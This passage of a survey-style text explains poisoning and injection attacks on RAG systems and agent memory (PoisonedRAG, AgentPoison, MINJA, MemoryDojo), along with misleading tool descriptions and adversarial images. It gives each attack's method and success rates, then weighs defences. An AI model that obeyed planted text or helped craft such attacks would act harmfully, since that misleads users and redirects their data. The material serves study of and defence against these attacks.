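The system then adds the few texts with the highest scores to the model's prompt.

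*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker can plant texts that make a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. Each planted text has two parts. One resembles the question, so that the text scores highly enough for the retriever to pick it. The other is a short passage, written by a language model, that presents the false answer as fact, so that the system's model will repeat it. The attacker doesn't need to see the stored documents or query the system.

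The researchers tested 100 factual questions on each of three collections and planted five texts per question. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the system, running on Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer.

| Collection | Stored texts | Question part only | False passage only | Injected command | Both parts (PoisonedRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 3 | 69 | 62 | 97 |
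| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 6 | 100 | 93 | 99 |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 2 | 57 | 71 | 91 |

Five planted texts are about 0.0002 percent of the smallest collection, but that share matters little because a planted text competes only with texts that resemble the question. The number of texts the system retrieves matters more. In these tests it retrieved five, the same number the attacker had planted, so the model often received no genuine text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) weakens the objection that the attack depends on filling the results with planted texts, because it describes an attack that needs only one per question.

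This attack resembles targeted poisoning, since the attacker chooses certain inputs in advance and corrupts stored data rather than the inputs themselves. But nobody trains a model on that data, so deleting the planted texts ends the attack, whereas removing poisoned training examples has no effect until the developer retrains the model.

Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" but classify it as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads. Zou and colleagues distinguish their attack from training-data poisoning, because it does not alter the training data, and from prompt injection, because its texts contain false information instead of commands. The "injected command" column shows the results when they planted commands instead.

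### False entries in an agent's memory

An agent with long-term memory saves facts or records of earlier tasks and retrieves those that resemble the current request. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, planted records that the agent would retrieve only when a request contained a trigger. To find the trigger, they minimised

L_uni + λ · L_cpt.

L_uni falls as requests containing the trigger move away from ordinary requests in the retriever's embedding space, and L_cpt falls as the triggered requests move closer to one another. The planted records also contain the trigger, so they become the nearest matches for any request that includes it. Further conditions keep the trigger readable and make the model likely to take the attacker's chosen action.

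The researchers planted 20 entries among a driving agent's 23,000 or so stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and 2 among a medical-records agent's 700 or so records. In 81.2 percent of tests on average, everything the agent retrieved came from the attacker, which is the "over 80 percent" success rate in the paper's abstract. After retrieving the planted records, agents took the attacker's chosen action 59.4 percent of the time. The intended harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6 percent of all tests. This figure may include ordinary mistakes, since the question-answering agent running on Llama 3 was right only about half the time without any attack.

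AgentPoison behaves like a backdoor, but the hidden behaviour comes from records in the agent's memory and disappears if someone deletes them. The attacker needs a way to write to the memory and to get the trigger into a user's request.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements with an attack called MINJA, which works when many users share one memory. The attacker asks a hospital's agent about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent saves its reasoning, and the attacker repeats the process, shortening the claim each time until the memory holds ordinary-looking questions about A, paired with reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these records as examples and looks up the wrong patient.

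On average, 98.2 percent of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8 percent of later queries about the victim went wrong. This failure rate ranged from 57 percent for patient records to 98.9 percent for a shopping agent. In a further test on patient records, it fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent when the number of other users' queries rose from 25 to 100, but it hardly changed for two other agent tasks. Giving each user a separate memory blocks the attack unless the attacker takes over the victim's account.

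An outsider may be able to poison an agent's memory just by sending an email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, attacks of this kind got into memory about 98 percent of the time and affected a later task about 60 percent of the time.

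In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through a series of separate tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. They added the attacker's text only during the first task. The table gives percentages for texts that another model had repeatedly revised to work better with each memory system.

| Memory system | Text stored, at least in part | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that served the attacker | Runs with at least one such task |
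|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98 | 93 | 44 | 71 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 31 | 9 | 30 |
| Letta | 96 | 72 | 46 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 77 | 72 | 21 | 40 |
| Memora | 99 | 93 | 30 | 67 |

Few attacks failed because the system hadn't stored the attacker's text. Graphiti resisted the attacks best because its search returns short facts, which can leave out the attacker's text even when the system has stored all of it. Without the revisions, between 8 and 21 percent of later tasks served the attacker's goal.

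The poison could also spread within the memory. An agent that acted on a poisoned entry might save a record of what it had done and retrieve that record later. Between 37 and 63 percent of the poisoned retrievals included such records, so deleting the original entry may not be enough.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held other content, as in one of MINJA's tests. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory and then mixed tasks from different areas, at most 5.3 percent of later tasks served the attacker, and none did with Letta. With Memora, 45 percent of runs still included at least one such task. Tests that start with an empty memory probably overstate the risk to an agent that someone has used for months.

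### Tool descriptions, images and reused sessions

An agent program usually puts a short description of each tool in the model's prompt, as Greshake and colleagues did with their test assistant. Whoever publishes a tool can carry out indirect prompt injection by writing an instruction into its description. The instruction may then enter the prompt in every session, even if the user never needs that tool, until someone removes or corrects it. A description that contains no instruction but misrepresents the tool, for example as the safest way to send files, is closer to a false document in a store. If the tool's code steals the files, the attack also involves ordinary malware.

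A picture on a web page can carry a prompt injection or an evasion attack. Greshake and colleagues hid written instructions in an image, which is prompt injection. An attacker can also compute small pixel changes that make a shopping agent mistake one product for another, which is evasion. If the changes make the model write a command that the agent program then runs, the attack uses the method of evasion for the purpose of injection. The picture normally affects the agent only while it is in the agent's context. Anthropic's browser agent uses classifiers to check for commands in manipulated images, hidden text and deceptive interface elements. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks on one type of input can defeat models that combine several, so text on the same page may not correct a misread picture.

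Prompt injection becomes data poisoning when a developer trains a model on traces from a hijacked session. Boisvert and colleagues did this when they trained a student model on a hijacked teacher's traces. After the training, deleting the page that carried the injection doesn't repair the student.

| Case | What the attacker alters | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
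| Instruction in an email | Text the agent reads | When the agent reads it | Until the text leaves the context | Indirect prompt injection |
| Planted document | A searchable store | When someone asks the chosen question | Until someone deletes it | Targeted poisoning, but without training |
| False memory | Saved facts or records | During a later, related task | Until someone deletes it and any copies | The same, or a backdoor if it needs a trigger |
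| Misleading tool description | Text supplied with a tool | When the program loads the tool | Until someone removes or corrects it | Indirect prompt injection |
| Adversarial image | Pixels | When the agent views the page | Until the image leaves the context | Evasion, sometimes also injection |
| Hijacked session reused for training | Training examples | After the next training run | Until training removes the behaviour | Data poisoning |

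### Old classes or a software flaw

On one view, prompt injection and poisoned memory are new forms of the old attack classes. The three axes from 2006 still apply. For example, an injected instruction to forward a particular contract is an exploratory, targeted attack. The old methods also carry over, since AgentPoison and the white-box version of PoisonedRAG both search for text with techniques based on HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues developed for evasion.

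If this is right, defenders should adapt existing machine-learning defences, such as training models to ignore planted instructions, filtering stored data and detecting attacks. Their known weaknesses remain. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check queries for MINJA. A prompt written for the medical agent caught 131 of 135 attack queries in the patient-records test but none against the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 123 in the patient-records test but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. Another defence has the model consider each retrieved text separately and then combines the results, much like the majority votes that protect against poisoned training data. Chen and colleagues point out that this fails when every retrieved text comes from the attacker.

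The other position is that prompt injection is closer to a software flaw in which a program runs data as code. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted text to executing arbitrary code. The model reads the text correctly and follows an instruction in it, as its developer trained it to do, but the instruction came from someone with no right to give it. A classifier fooled by an altered image of a panda, by contrast, has misread its input.

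People usually compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no equivalent fix, because they don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. In an example reported by The Record, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

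On this view, the designer should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through narrow, well-defined interfaces. An agent that reads strangers' email but can't send any is much less useful to an attacker, even if it often obeys injected instructions, though it is also less useful to its owner.

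Separating instructions from data wouldn't stop every case in the table. PoisonedRAG's passages and the email about a colleague's new address contain no commands, so a model that never followed instructions in a document could still treat their contents as true. The older work on poisoning is a better guide for these cases, because the defender has to decide which sources to trust and which records to keep. Torres and colleagues tested rules for what an agent may save, together with a screen for the memories it retrieves. They report that these defenses greatly reduced their attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

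Limits on an agent's actions also protect against some false facts. If the user has to confirm every new address, the agent can't silently send a message to the attacker. But such limits don't protect someone who asks a RAG system a factual question and acts on a false answer.
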